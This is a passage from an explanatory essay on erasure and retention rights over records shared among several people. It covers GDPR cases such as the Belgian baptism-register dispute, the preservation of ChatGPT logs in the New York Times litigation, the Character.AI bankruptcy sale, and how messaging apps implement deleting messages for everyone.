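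COMECE has a stronger argument that resembles Ben's. Suppose a former Catholic marries a non-Catholic in a civil ceremony and the marriage fails. The other spouse later wants to become a Catholic and asks the Church to annul the marriage. The former Catholic's baptism is relevant evidence, and erasing it could spoil the other spouse's case. Nobody can know in advance which entries someone else will need, but that is true of almost any record. If it were enough to defeat an erasure request, few records would ever be erased.

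The court heard the case on 30 June 2026, and on 1 October Advocate General Laila Medina, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, gave her opinion. *So argumentieren die EuGH-Schlussanträge zum Löschen im Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026) explains that she reasoned in two steps. The first was erasure for unlawful processing, which depends on whether the Church had a legal basis for holding the data until JM asked for erasure. The second was erasure after an objection, which concerns the future of data the Church had held lawfully until then. On the first point, Medina thought the Church could rely on legitimate interest and that the GDPR's exception for religious bodies covered the sensitive data about JM's faith.

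On the second, the Church must show compelling grounds. The CJEU's *Abogada General Medina* (2026), a press release on the opinion, gives the main ground: Catholics can receive baptism only once, so the Church needs to know who has received it. Medina accepts that this could be compelling, but the Belgian court must check whether the Church really needs JM's data for this purpose and whether its interest outweighs his. The court should consider why he wants the data erased and how a refusal would affect him. Even if the Church loses on this point, it might keep the data for public archives or historical research, under strict conditions.

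Medina gave a clear answer on the note in the margin. If the Church has no right to keep the data, crossing it out but leaving it legible is not erasure. The diocese must make the data unreadable, so that nobody can easily identify JM, but it need not remove the page and may leave the fact that a baptism took place at that time and place. Redaction would preserve the records of strangers on the back of the page, but it could remove information about others named in JM's entry. His parents' names and the date would probably identify him, so the diocese might have to cover the parents' names too, and with them much of the record that COMECE wants to preserve on their behalf. JM was born in the mid-1950s, though, so his parents may no longer be alive, and the GDPR does not protect the dead.

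*Löschen aus dem Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026) reports that COMECE replied in November, accepting Medina's view of the legal basis but saying she underrates the effects on other people. COMECE argues that if the registers become unreliable, doubts will spread to other sacraments, including those of third parties. Medina had pointed out that witnesses can also prove a baptism. COMECE answers that witnesses may not be available and that their word is not conclusive in church proceedings. That is a fair point about a baptism in 1955, but whether the Church needs proof about a man who wants nothing more to do with it is a separate question.

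Both sides object to the weight Medina gives to distress. COMECE argues that nobody can measure distress objectively, and that the same argument would apply to many other truthful historical records. From the secular side, the lawyer Clemens Lintschinger argues in *Einmal katholisch getauft, für immer im Taufbuch gespeichert?* (2026) that nobody should have to prove a trauma to get their data deleted. His criticism is really about Article 21, which makes an objection depend on the person's particular situation. Distress can strengthen a request under that article, but a person can have other reasons, and the controller still has to justify the record.

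National authorities have disagreed about the remedy. *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection*, from BvD, a German association of data protection officers, contrasts the Belgian regulator with the Irish one, which proposed adding a statement that the person "no longer wishes to be identified as a Roman Catholic". In France, a man asked the Angers diocese to erase his entry in the baptism records. The regulator closed his complaint, and the courts ruled against him. Service-Public's *The deletion of his name from the baptism records may be refused* (2024) explains that the Church may refuse such requests.

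A note keeps the record accurate and useful to everybody else in it, and the GDPR already lets people complete their data with a supplementary statement. It also adds information. Before 2021 JM's entry showed that his parents had him baptised, and now it also shows that he rejected the Church. For the loan, a note would often be the best remedy, because "repaid on 12 June" protects Ana's reputation and preserves Ben's history. For Dan, a note would make things worse, because the message would still mention his epilepsy and would now add that he wants nobody to know.

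The judges are still deliberating. InfoVaticana expects the judgment in 2027 (*El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027*, 5 December 2026). The court often follows its advocates general but does not have to. If it agrees with Medina, holders of shared records will have to weigh each request individually and black out any data they no longer have the right to keep.

### California, and changes in Europe

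In California, by contrast, the right to deletion depends on where the company got the data. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, as it has applied since 2023, people can ask a business to delete personal information about them "which the business has collected from the consumer". The company behind Ben's assistant collected the summary from Ben, so neither Ana nor Dan can use this right to have it deleted. Ana could use it against the messaging company, if the Act covers that company and it stores her message, because she sent the message herself.

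Unlike Article 17, the Act also provides that its rights may not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of other people, and that a deletion request does not extend to information that "belongs to, or the business maintains on behalf of, another natural person". A business need not look for other people who might have a claim, and it need not act at all if several people dispute their rights to the same information. The Act serves Ben very well but gives Dan almost nothing, since the information about him always came from somebody else. The European approach seems better for the diagnosis and the Californian one for the loan.

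California has closed part of this gap for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Under its Delete Act of 2023, residents can send one request to all registered brokers through a state website, and brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. That would help Dan if someone sold his diagnosis, but not while it stays in Ben's notes.

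The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would not amend Article 17, but two of its clauses would affect erasure from AI systems. One would let companies process sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite their efforts to keep it out. They would have to remove the data when they found it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's outputs. A note in an assistant's memory is easy to remove, so Dan should lose little there.

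Under the other clause, companies that rely on legitimate interest to develop or operate AI would have to give people an unconditional right to object. If it became law and covered assistant memory, Ana would no longer need to give reasons, and the company could not refuse on the ground that Ben's interests outweigh hers. Ben would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, and Chloe would lose the balancing test, her only real argument.

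## Claims to obtain or keep a shared record

Article 17 gives Ben and Chloe no formal part in Ana's erasure request, but Ben, Chloe, Ana and Dan can each ask the same companies for copies of the data about themselves. Heirs, opponents in a lawsuit and the creditors of a failed company may also have claims to a record they did not help make. Some of these claims have preserved conversations after their writers deleted them.

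### Copies of data that also concerns others

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask a controller whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy, without giving a reason. The EDPB interprets this right broadly in its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), so the copy may include data that also concerns other people, such as a history of incoming and outgoing messages. In *Right of access* (2025), the Board advises organisations to give requesters the data itself and not just a summary. Chloe can therefore ask the messaging company for the thread, if it stores one, and Ana can ask the company behind Ben's assistant for its note about her loan. Nobody can use Article 15 to obtain data from Ben's own phone, because of the household exemption.

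The EDPB breaks Article 15's condition about the rights and freedoms of others into steps:

1. The controller checks whether giving the copy would harm somebody else's rights. A general worry is not enough, and the controller must be able to demonstrate the effect in the case at hand.
2. If it would, the controller weighs everyone's interests, considering how likely and how severe the harm is, and tries to reconcile them. Usually this means making the information about other people illegible and handing over the rest.
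3. Only if the interests cannot be reconciled does the controller decide whose right prevails.

A controller that withholds anything must, within a month, give the requester reasons specific to the case and say that the requester can complain to a regulator or go to court.

In one of the Board's examples, an adult who was in the care of a youth welfare office as a child wants the file, which also describes parents, social workers and other children. The office may not refuse the whole file, but it may black out names where it can justify doing so. In another, a customer wants the recording of his call to a shop. The shop can give him all of it, including the employee's voice, because the employee is hard to identify, the conversation was about business and the customer took part.

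Chloe's request for the thread resembles the phone call, since she was in the conversation and has already read every message. But a fresh copy would be easier to forward, and the epilepsy diagnosis is not hers, so the company should black out the sentence that mentions it and send the rest.

Dan's request is more awkward for Ben. Besides a copy, Article 15 entitles people to information about the processing, including whatever the controller knows about the source of data that it did not collect from them. According to the EDPB, the condition that protects other people does not apply to this information. If Dan shows that a note is about him, the company may have to tell him that it came from Ben's conversations, even if it redacts the copy to protect other people. Dan could then soon work out that Ana was the original source.

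The Irish Data Protection Commission published guidance after a housing charity became worried that abusers were using access requests to find out details of their victims. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), an identified risk of harm to other people can justify withholding their data, and where release is highly likely to cause significant harm, the Commission presumes that the controller may restrict access. Controllers should record their reasoning, how they reached the decision, and what they did to consider everybody's rights. There is some tension with the EDPB's rule that a requester's purpose is irrelevant, but the two are compatible because a controller can see that a file contains a former partner's new address without knowing why the requester wants it.

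Arthur Cox, which advises companies on such requests, thinks the guidance as a whole strongly favours requesters, and points out that no authority has the job of explaining how to balance access against competing rights. The complaint seems fair. The Irish regulator receives more than 1,000 complaints a year about access, nearly all of them presumably from people who got too little, since people rarely find out when a controller has wrongly handed over their data.

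Article 15 does not oblige a company to keep anything, so it is a weak way to preserve a record. However, the EDPB wants controllers that store data only briefly to make sure it is not lost while they handle a request. By the same reasoning, if Ben asked for his notes a day before Ana demanded erasure, the company ought to send him a copy before deleting them. If the company had already erased the notes at Ana's request, Ben would get nothing.

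### Taking data to another service

Article 20, on moving data to another service, covers less than Article 15. It applies only to data that the person provided and that the controller processes automatically, with the person's consent or under a contract. Ben could take his conversations with the assistant to a competitor. He probably could not insist on taking the summary, because European regulators do not count data that a company derives from what people provided as provided by them.

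Article 20(4) contains the same condition about the rights of others, and it matters more here. A copy that Chloe saves on her laptop is likely to stay there, but data is moved so that another company can use it. Ana's words would then be subject to the terms of a company she may never have heard of.

*Shared and competing rights* describes two prototypes that the design studio Projects by IF built to see how people would react to being asked about data they share. In the first, a member who leaves an invented social network called FriendShare requests an archive of everything they did there. Everyone with data in the archive gets a notification and chooses what information about them it will include. In the second, an invented internet provider called Squid lets customers download their home's browsing history, but only if every person registered at the address agrees. If they can't agree,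 they can appeal to a mediation service.

Projects by IF found that people were very positive about receiving an alert when someone else transfers data about them, although its designers suspect such alerts may be impractical. It made the prototypes to provoke discussion and reports no numbers, so the findings only indicate what people would like.

The FriendShare design is better than Squid's rule. Like the photo system ConsenShare, it lets each person decide only about their own part. But it tells everyone that the member is leaving, which someone escaping a bad relationship might want to keep quiet. It also would not notify Dan if he had no account, even if half the archive was about him. Squid's rule gives every housemate a veto but misses guests who used the connection. It also assumes that agreement is freely given, which is doubtful in the homes where one person most wants to know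 what another has been reading.

### Messages after a death

In December 2012 an underground train in Berlin hit and killed a 15-year-old girl. The train's driver was claiming compensation, and her parents hoped her Facebook messages would show whether she had taken her own life. Her mother had the password, but Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page, which locked her out. A Berlin court sided with the mother in 2015. The appeal court reversed the decision in 2017, ruling that the secrecy of telecommunications protected the people the girl had written to.

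On 12 July 2018 the German Federal Court of Justice ruled for parents who sought access to their dead child's Facebook account. Under German law, heirs take over a dead person's contracts, and the court found nothing in the contract with Facebook that prevented this. Facebook argued that the account was too personal to inherit. The court replied that heirs also inherit letters and diaries, and saw no reason to treat digital messages differently.

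The harder part concerned her friends, who had not expected her mother to read what they wrote. The court gave three reasons why their interests did not prevail:

- A person who sends a message on Facebook sends it to an account. They can trust Facebook not to deliver it to another account, but they cannot count on nobody else ever reading it. While the recipient is alive, she may show it to someone or a stranger may get into the account, and after her death her heirs may take it over.
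- Telecommunications secrecy keeps messages from outsiders. An heir who takes the account holder's place is not an outsider.
- Processing the friends' data was lawful under the GDPR. Facebook needed to do it to perform its contracts with the friends themselves, who had asked it to deliver messages to that account and keep them available there. The parents also had a legitimate interest that outweighed the friends' interests, partly because of the driver's claim.

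The first reason is the weakest, because people do not accept a risk merely because it exists, and most teenagers who confide in a friend have not considered that the friend's parents might inherit the conversation. The comparison with letters is better, since anyone who writes a letter takes the same risk. But an account keeps everything its owner did not delete, rather than only the letters she chose to keep. In this case that came to more than 14,000 pages, which Facebook gave the parents as a PDF on a USB stick when it tried to comply. In August 2020 the same court held that this was not enough, and that Facebook had to let them into the account as their daughter had used it, though not to post or write from it.

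If Ben died, this rule would help his heirs collect the money Ana owed him, because they would inherit both the debt and the message that proves it. They would also learn about Dan's health, and neither of the court's grounds under the GDPR lifts the separate ban on processing health data. A company could protect both the heirs' interests and Dan's by hiding the sentence about him, but it would have to read the messages first, which the friends would probably like even less.

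Under the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law that most American states have adopted, an executor can normally obtain a catalogue of a dead person's messages, showing who wrote to whom and when. To obtain the content, the executor needs a court order or the dead person's consent, which the person can give in a will or through a tool on the service itself. An instruction given through the tool overrides the will, and either overrides the service's terms.

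Under these rules the parents in Berlin would probably have received a list of their daughter's correspondents, since few 15-year-olds leave instructions about their accounts. Ben's executor would learn that Ana wrote to him in March, but not that she promised to repay him. The American default protects correspondents better, but only as a side effect. Neither system lets them object, so if Ben had consented, his executor could read everything without Ana's agreement.

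### Evidence for people who have been wronged

Someone who has received threats or lost money to a fraudster needs the messages much more than Ben, who needs to prove a debt. They also need more of them, because one message may look harmless without those that came before it. In a fraud, the name on the account is usually false, so the dates, account identifiers and payment details may be the only way to identify the fraudster. These records are also the personal data of the harasser or fraudster, who has a strong motive to ask for their deletion. The GDPR's exception for legal claims exists partly for such cases.

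In American civil cases, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data, including data it would normally delete. Lawyers call the instruction to preserve the data a litigation hold. If the data is lost and cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can also tell the jury to assume the data was unfavorable to that party. The duty binds only the parties, not the messaging company or Chloe, who may clear her phone whenever she likes.

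Victims of crime can go to the police, who have stronger legal powers. American investigators can require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and renew the request once, while they seek a warrant or a court order. Since August 2026, authorities in the European Union can send a preservation order directly to a provider in another member state. The order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. These measures only prevent deletion, and the police need a separate order to see the data, so preservation has little effect on the other people in the conversation unless a court later finds a reason to disclose the data.

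The interests of people outside a dispute can justify limiting what a claimant shows, but should rarely limit what the claimant keeps. If Ben cut the diagnosis out of his only copy, Ana could argue that he had also edited the rest. He would do better to keep the original intact, show a mediator a version with Dan's half blacked out, and produce the original only if Ana disputes that version. People who have been harassed may want a similar arrangement for themselves, because they need the messages kept but don't want to see them every time they open the app.

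### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained AI models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which contain its conversations with the public, as evidence of what it produced for real users.

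In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge managing the exchange of evidence, refused such a broad order. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and did not tell her whether it would set anything aside without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang directed it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that a user or a privacy law required it to delete.

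OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order suspended these deletions for ordinary consumers. Wang later clarified that it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and it had no effect on business customers whose contracts provide for no storage. In June 2025 she turned down a ChatGPT user who had asked to join the case to object. That month Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the litigation, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference has some force even though most people surely delete chats for other reasons, because if even a few delete for that reason, the remaining logs would understate the copying.

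The duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) that Wang signed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to several dozen web domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

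The exception for Europe depends on where the request came from. If Ben had pasted the group chat into ChatGPT at home in the EU and deleted it that June, OpenAI would no longer have to keep it for the publishers. If he had done so on a trip to New York, OpenAI would still have to keep the copy, including the diagnosis of a man who had never left Europe. The American order would not count under the GDPR as a legal duty that justifies keeping data, because only duties under EU law or the law of a member state count.

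In a separate dispute, the publishers sought 20 million anonymised conversations from the billions that OpenAI had retained and nobody had deleted. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) explains, and again left out business customers. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her orders, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He wrote on 5 January 2026 that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports.

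OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but there are good reasons to use a large random sample. A search finds only what its terms match, and it can't show how rare copying is. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), by the authors' advocacy site PayAuthors, summarises a brief of 23 October 2026 in which OpenAI relied on the logs it had fought to withhold. OpenAI said that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The random error in such a count is roughly its square root, so another sample of that size could easily have contained 19 or 29. A sample of one million would have contained about one, and quite possibly none, so the court could have learned very little from it.

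As a result, strangers' lawyers received millions of conversations that have nothing to do with newspapers. Removing names protects the account holders better than the people they write about, whom a phrase like "my brother" can still identify. Only OpenAI argued for users' privacy, though it had its own reasons to resist, and nobody represented the people users wrote about, such as Dan.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing search tools, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could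 decide the main questions without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### Chat logs in a bankruptcy

A company that cannot pay its debts has to sell what it owns, and its users' data may be among its most valuable assets. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

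Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy promises not to pass on customers' personal information can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and quoted a chatbot's assurance to a user that nothing from their conversation would go anywhere without permission (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). At the urging of a coalition of states, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the office chose the privacy expert Lucy Thompson (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

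Smirks and Pangs Acquisition first agreed to pay 10 million dollars for the platform. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract depended on a court order moving the chats to the buyer without further consent from users. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, and *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) sets out their case. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and people had used the characters as friends, therapists and doctors. It also included IP addresses and the risk scores that the platform had assigned to some users. The states argued that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data.

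Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that no account of a user under 18 will move. The sale still needs the judge's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026. If the judge approves the sale, the company expects to complete it around the end of that month.

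The company's denial is partly convincing. Deleting everything would have been the simplest way to protect privacy, but people who want to keep years of conversations would have lost them, and they have a claim to retention too. The main issue is what the buyer may do with the data afterwards. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to Character.AI's privacy standards, but that gives users much less protection than a duty written into the court's order.

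Families are suing Character.AI over claims that its chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, and the children's chats are likely to be their main evidence. If the company deleted the minors' accounts left behind after the sale, it would protect most of those children but could ruin the cases of those who were harmed. A litigation hold should prevent that for the families already in court, but not necessarily for those who have yet to sue.

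Excluding minors' accounts from the sale also doesn't exclude all data about minors. Children who gave a false age have accounts that count as adults', and a mother who told a character about her son's eating disorder did so from an adult's account. The son has little protection under American bankruptcy law, which defines personal information mainly as details that customers supply about themselves to get a product or service. A user who distrusts the buyer can delete the account before the sale closes, and the son could ask his mother to do so if he knew what she had written.

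## Deleting messages and documents that others hold

Closing an account removes the copy a company stores but not the copies on other people's devices. Most messaging apps therefore offer to delete a message "for everyone", though they can't guarantee that every copy is removed. The apps differ a good deal in who may delete a message this way, how long after it is sent they may do so, and whether anyone else finds out.

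### How an app removes a message from someone else's phone

WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages end to end, so only the devices in a conversation can read them. *Careless Whisper* (Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues, 2024) explains that when Ana sends a message, her phone encrypts a separate copy for every phone and computer that Ben and Chloe use. The company's server only passes these copies on. When Ana taps "Delete for everyone", her phone sends each device another message with an instruction to delete the original, which the app on that device carries out.

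The receiving app also enforces the time limit. When Gegenhuber and colleagues sent delete instructions too late, the apps confirmed receiving them but left the messages in place. Because delete instructions trigger no notification, a stalker can send them repeatedly and work out from the speed of the confirmations when somebody is using their phone.

Telegram keeps ordinary chats on its own servers, and every device shows what the server holds. Its developer page, *messages.deleteMessages*, describes a command that deletes a list of messages, with an optional "revoke" setting that deletes them for everyone in the chat. Deleting messages from a server is probably more reliable than sending deletion instructions to each phone, but it requires a company that can read the messages.

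With either method, an app can remove only what it controls. Signal's *Delete for everyone* calls the feature "a best effort" and warns that quoted replies stay, so if Ben quoted Ana's message, her words would remain in his reply. Bitdefender, a security company, says WhatsApp's deletion can't erase screenshots, downloaded media, notification previews or existing backups, among other things. It can't erase exported chats either.

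Some copies survive without anyone intending it. *Telegram privacy fails again* (Mishra, 2019) found that a deleted image remained in a folder on the recipient's phone. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect's Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reported that in 2026 the FBI recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app had been removed, because the phone had saved them in its notification database. 404 Media later reported that Apple had changed the software so that iPhones no longer keep such copies.

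A recipient can also use a modified app that does not carry out delete instructions. Telegram lets outside developers build their own apps, but its terms forbid "preventing self-destructing content from disappearing". Developers who break the terms have ten days to fix the app before they lose access. This should deter developers of popular apps, but Telegram is unlikely to notice what one person does on their own computer.

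None of these methods affects the summary in Ben's AI assistant. It is in another company's system, and no delete instruction goes there.

### Who may delete, for how long, and who finds out

In 2017, WhatsApp began letting users delete messages for everyone within seven minutes of sending them. MacRumors (2017) reported WhatsApp's warning that recipients might see a message before it disappeared or if the deletion failed. The limit later rose to 1 hour, 8 minutes and 16 seconds, and in 2022 to about 60 hours, according to gHacks' *WhatsApp now lets you delete messages after 2 days*. According to Morgan's *WhatsApp tips and tricks*, a deleted message leaves the words "This message was deleted", and a group's administrator can delete other members' messages. In the test version that MacRumors' *WhatsApp Group Admins Can Delete Any Message for Everyone in Latest Beta* (2022) describes, the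 thread also showed which administrator had deleted the message.

Telegram went much further in the other direction. Until 2019 its users could delete only their own messages, and only within 48 hours of sending them. Telegram's *Taking Back Our Right to Privacy* announced that either person in a private chat could delete any message for both sides, at any time and "without leaving a trace". Either can also delete the whole chat from both devices in two taps. Gizmodo pointed out that the other person doesn't have to agree and gets no alert.

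For chats in general, including groups, Telegram's privacy policy gives senders at least 48 hours to delete a message for everyone, according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. According to a later post, *Auto-Delete, Widgets and Expiring Invite Links*, users can do so at any time.

Email has no general way to remove a message that has arrived. Gmail's "Undo Send" works by delaying sending for up to 30 seconds. Microsoft Outlook can recall a message, but only when the same organisation runs both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes.

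| Service | Who can delete for others | Time limit | Trace in the thread | Alert to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Sender, group administrators | About two days for senders | "This message was deleted" | No |
| Signal | Sender | 24 hours | A note that someone deleted a message | No |
| Telegram, private chat | Either person, including the other's messages | None | None | No |
| Telegram, group | Sender, administrators | At least 48 hours for senders | None | No |
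| Email between providers | Nobody | Gmail delays sending by up to 30 seconds | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Unlike an alert, a trace in the thread is visible only to someone who scrolls back to that point. If Ana deleted her promise in March, Ben might not notice until he looked for it in June.

On WhatsApp, Ana can delete the message for about two days. If she does, Ben loses his evidence but can see that a message was deleted, and he can ask her to confirm the loan while she still remembers it. Once the two days have passed, the message stays on his phone unless he or an administrator removes it. Signal works the same way with a shorter time limit. On Telegram, Ana could remove the message from the group without leaving any sign of it. If she had written to Ben privately, she could also remove his reply accepting June as the date. A borrower can therefore erase both sides of an agreement,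 and the lender can't show that the messages existed. If Ana had sent the message by email, Ben would keep all of it, including the diagnosis.

Dan cannot delete anything himself in any of these designs. Even if he found out in time, he would have to persuade Ana to do it, and once her time limit for deleting had passed, he would have to ask Ben and Chloe separately.

Editing a message is the closest option to redaction, which means removing one person's part of a record and keeping the rest. Within 15 minutes of sending her WhatsApp message, Ana could remove the sentence about Dan and keep the promise, and the others would see the new version with an "edited" label but not the original. Signal allows edits for 24 hours but lets people in the chat see earlier versions. This is a sensible way to protect Ben from a borrower who changes 2,000 euros to 200, but it also means the others could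 still read Dan's diagnosis.

WhatsApp applies a different rule to disappearing messages, which vanish after a period that users choose. WhatsApp's *Keep In Chat* (2023) explains that recipients can mark one to keep, but the app then tells the sender, who can veto it. "If you've sent the message, it's your choice", the company writes. In an ordinary chat, the choice passes to the recipient after about two days. Both rules are defensible if people know which kind of chat they are in. Ben could insist on an ordinary chat before lending money, but only if he thought of it in advance.

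GroupMe, a group chat app owned by Microsoft, lets each group's owner or administrators decide who can delete messages. Microsoft's *How do I delete messages in GroupMe?* lists three settings: authors and administrators can delete, only administrators can, or nobody can. Members can at least know the rule in advance, which some Telegram users also want. One complained on Telegram's bug tracker that people can't agree before a chat whether the other side may delete messages, though the old rules let them choose between secret chats with unlimited deletion and ordinary chats with a 48-hour limit.

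### Networks that nobody runs as a whole

Matrix is an open standard for chat that lets people on independent servers message each other. People choose a server much as they choose an email provider. If Ana, Ben and Chloe used three different servers, each server would have a copy of the thread. When Ana deletes a message, her server sends the others a deletion request, and software that follows the standard removes the text. The Matrix.org Foundation, which maintains the standard and runs the largest public server, warns that it cannot guarantee what other operators do.

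When the GDPR came into force in 2018, the foundation published its reading of the right to erasure and likened a Matrix message to an email. Someone who closes their email account cannot expect recipients' providers to delete the emails they sent. Under the foundation's policy, a user who leaves can ask the server to forget their messages. Registered users who already had access to the messages keep their copies, but people who join the room later and visitors without an account cannot see them. Some information the room needs to work, such as who joined and when, stays visible to everybody.

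The comparison with email is not quite right, because a newcomer to a chat room often sees its history, while a newcomer to an email conversation doesn't automatically. The policy removes that difference for messages from people who have left. It also suits Ana's message rather well, since Ben would keep his proof and Chloe her thread, while a fourth friend who joined in July would learn nothing about Dan. Nissenbaum's theory, which concerns where information flows, would support this result. But Ben and Chloe would still have the diagnosis, and Ana would have to give up her whole account to hide it from newcomers.

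It is less certain that the policy satisfies the law. Ben's phone falls under the household exemption, but the server that stores his copy belongs to an operator who may well be a controller. If so, Ana and Dan could each send the operator an erasure request, and the operator would need a better answer than an analogy with email.

### Shared documents and public answers

Deleting a sentence in a collaborative editor usually leaves it in the file. In Google Docs, anyone who can edit a document can view and restore earlier versions through its version history. If Ana typed her remark into a shared budget and then removed it, Ben could bring it back. She could copy the cleaned text into a new document, which starts without the old history, but only the owner can permanently delete the original.

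*ExD* (2023), which reviews research on deletion, reports that conflicts arise in shared folders because some members don't know that deleting an item removes it for everyone. They may think they are tidying their own folder when they are deleting a colleague's work. People can also make the opposite mistake and believe they have erased a sentence that is still there.

Deleting posts from a public forum also affects strangers who rely on them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced in May 2024 that it would give OpenAI access to its content. Some users tried to delete their most popular answers in protest. The site doesn't let authors delete an answer once the asker has accepted it, so some replaced the text with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals and suspended accounts, in at least one case for a week.

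The site's justification was that a post becomes part of a collective effort and stays useful after its author has lost interest. The licensing terms also supported its position, because contributors publish under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit.

The answers' usefulness is a good reason to keep them readable. Other people wrote the questions, corrected mistakes and built software on the solutions, and deletion would also hurt programmers who look for help later. But the protesters mostly didn't mind programmers reading their answers. They objected to a new use, by a company that might train a model on their work without crediting them, and deletion was their only way to resist it. A separate way to refuse that use would have met the objection without harming readers, although the licence gave the site little reason to offer one. Deletion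 would have done little to prevent the new use anyway, since the site had published copies of its whole database for years.

Stack Overflow will remove an author's name from a post on request. That works for an explanation of how to sort a list, but it wouldn't help with Ana's message, where the names are most of what matters. Strangers also wouldn't lose anything if her message disappeared, so the site's best argument for keeping a post doesn't apply to a private chat.

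### What senders and recipients expect

Many people misjudge what a delete button does. Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages*, had 125 people write and delete a message in WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger or Skype and then explain the effect. In WhatsApp, which asks whether to delete for oneself or for everyone, 80% explained it correctly, compared with 49% in Skype, where a single "Delete" button removed the message for everyone without saying so. Each app had only about 40 participants, but the gap is large, and clearer wording is an easy fix. More than 40% of the participants wanted to choose for whom each message is deleted.

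Schnitzler and colleagues also compared 17 messaging apps and found little agreement on how deletion should work. Time limits for deletion ran from two minutes in WeChat to 24 hours in Line. Among apps with a reply feature, only Line and Wire reliably removed quotations of a deleted message. The apps have changed since then, but people who use several still have to learn different rules.

In *Oops*, Warner, Lascau and colleagues surveyed 401 people about message deletion in general and 70 about using it to repair a mistake. Most knew about the feature but seldom used it. Recipients who noticed a deletion tended to become curious and make up explanations. For Ana, the notice WhatsApp leaves after a deletion could therefore attract more attention than the message did.

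*Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020), a survey of 191 people in Europe and the United States, found a similar suspicion about deleted social media posts. More than 80% of respondents had deleted at least one post, mainly because it was no longer relevant, yet most thought that a deletion suggests damaging content. They worried more about governments and other large data collectors noticing their deletions than about people they knew noticing. This weakens the case against deletion markers in a chat among friends, where only people who received the message see the marker.

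The same participants estimated that around 35% of their deletions came more than a week after posting. This estimate is for posts rather than messages, and people remember such things badly. But if messages are at all similar, a limit of one or two days prevents a large share of the deletions that people would like to make.

Yılmaz, Gasaway and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Retrospective Edits, Changes, and Deletion on Social Media*, interviewed 15 people about changes to old posts that others had answered or shared. Interviewees thought such changes essential for correcting mistakes, but feared that people would use them to deceive. They knew that deletion affects those who replied, and thought that markers and advance notice could reduce the harm. The interviews suggest that people can want to delete their own posts and still want a marker when others delete theirs, though a sample of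 15 can't show how common these views are.

### Unsending against keeping

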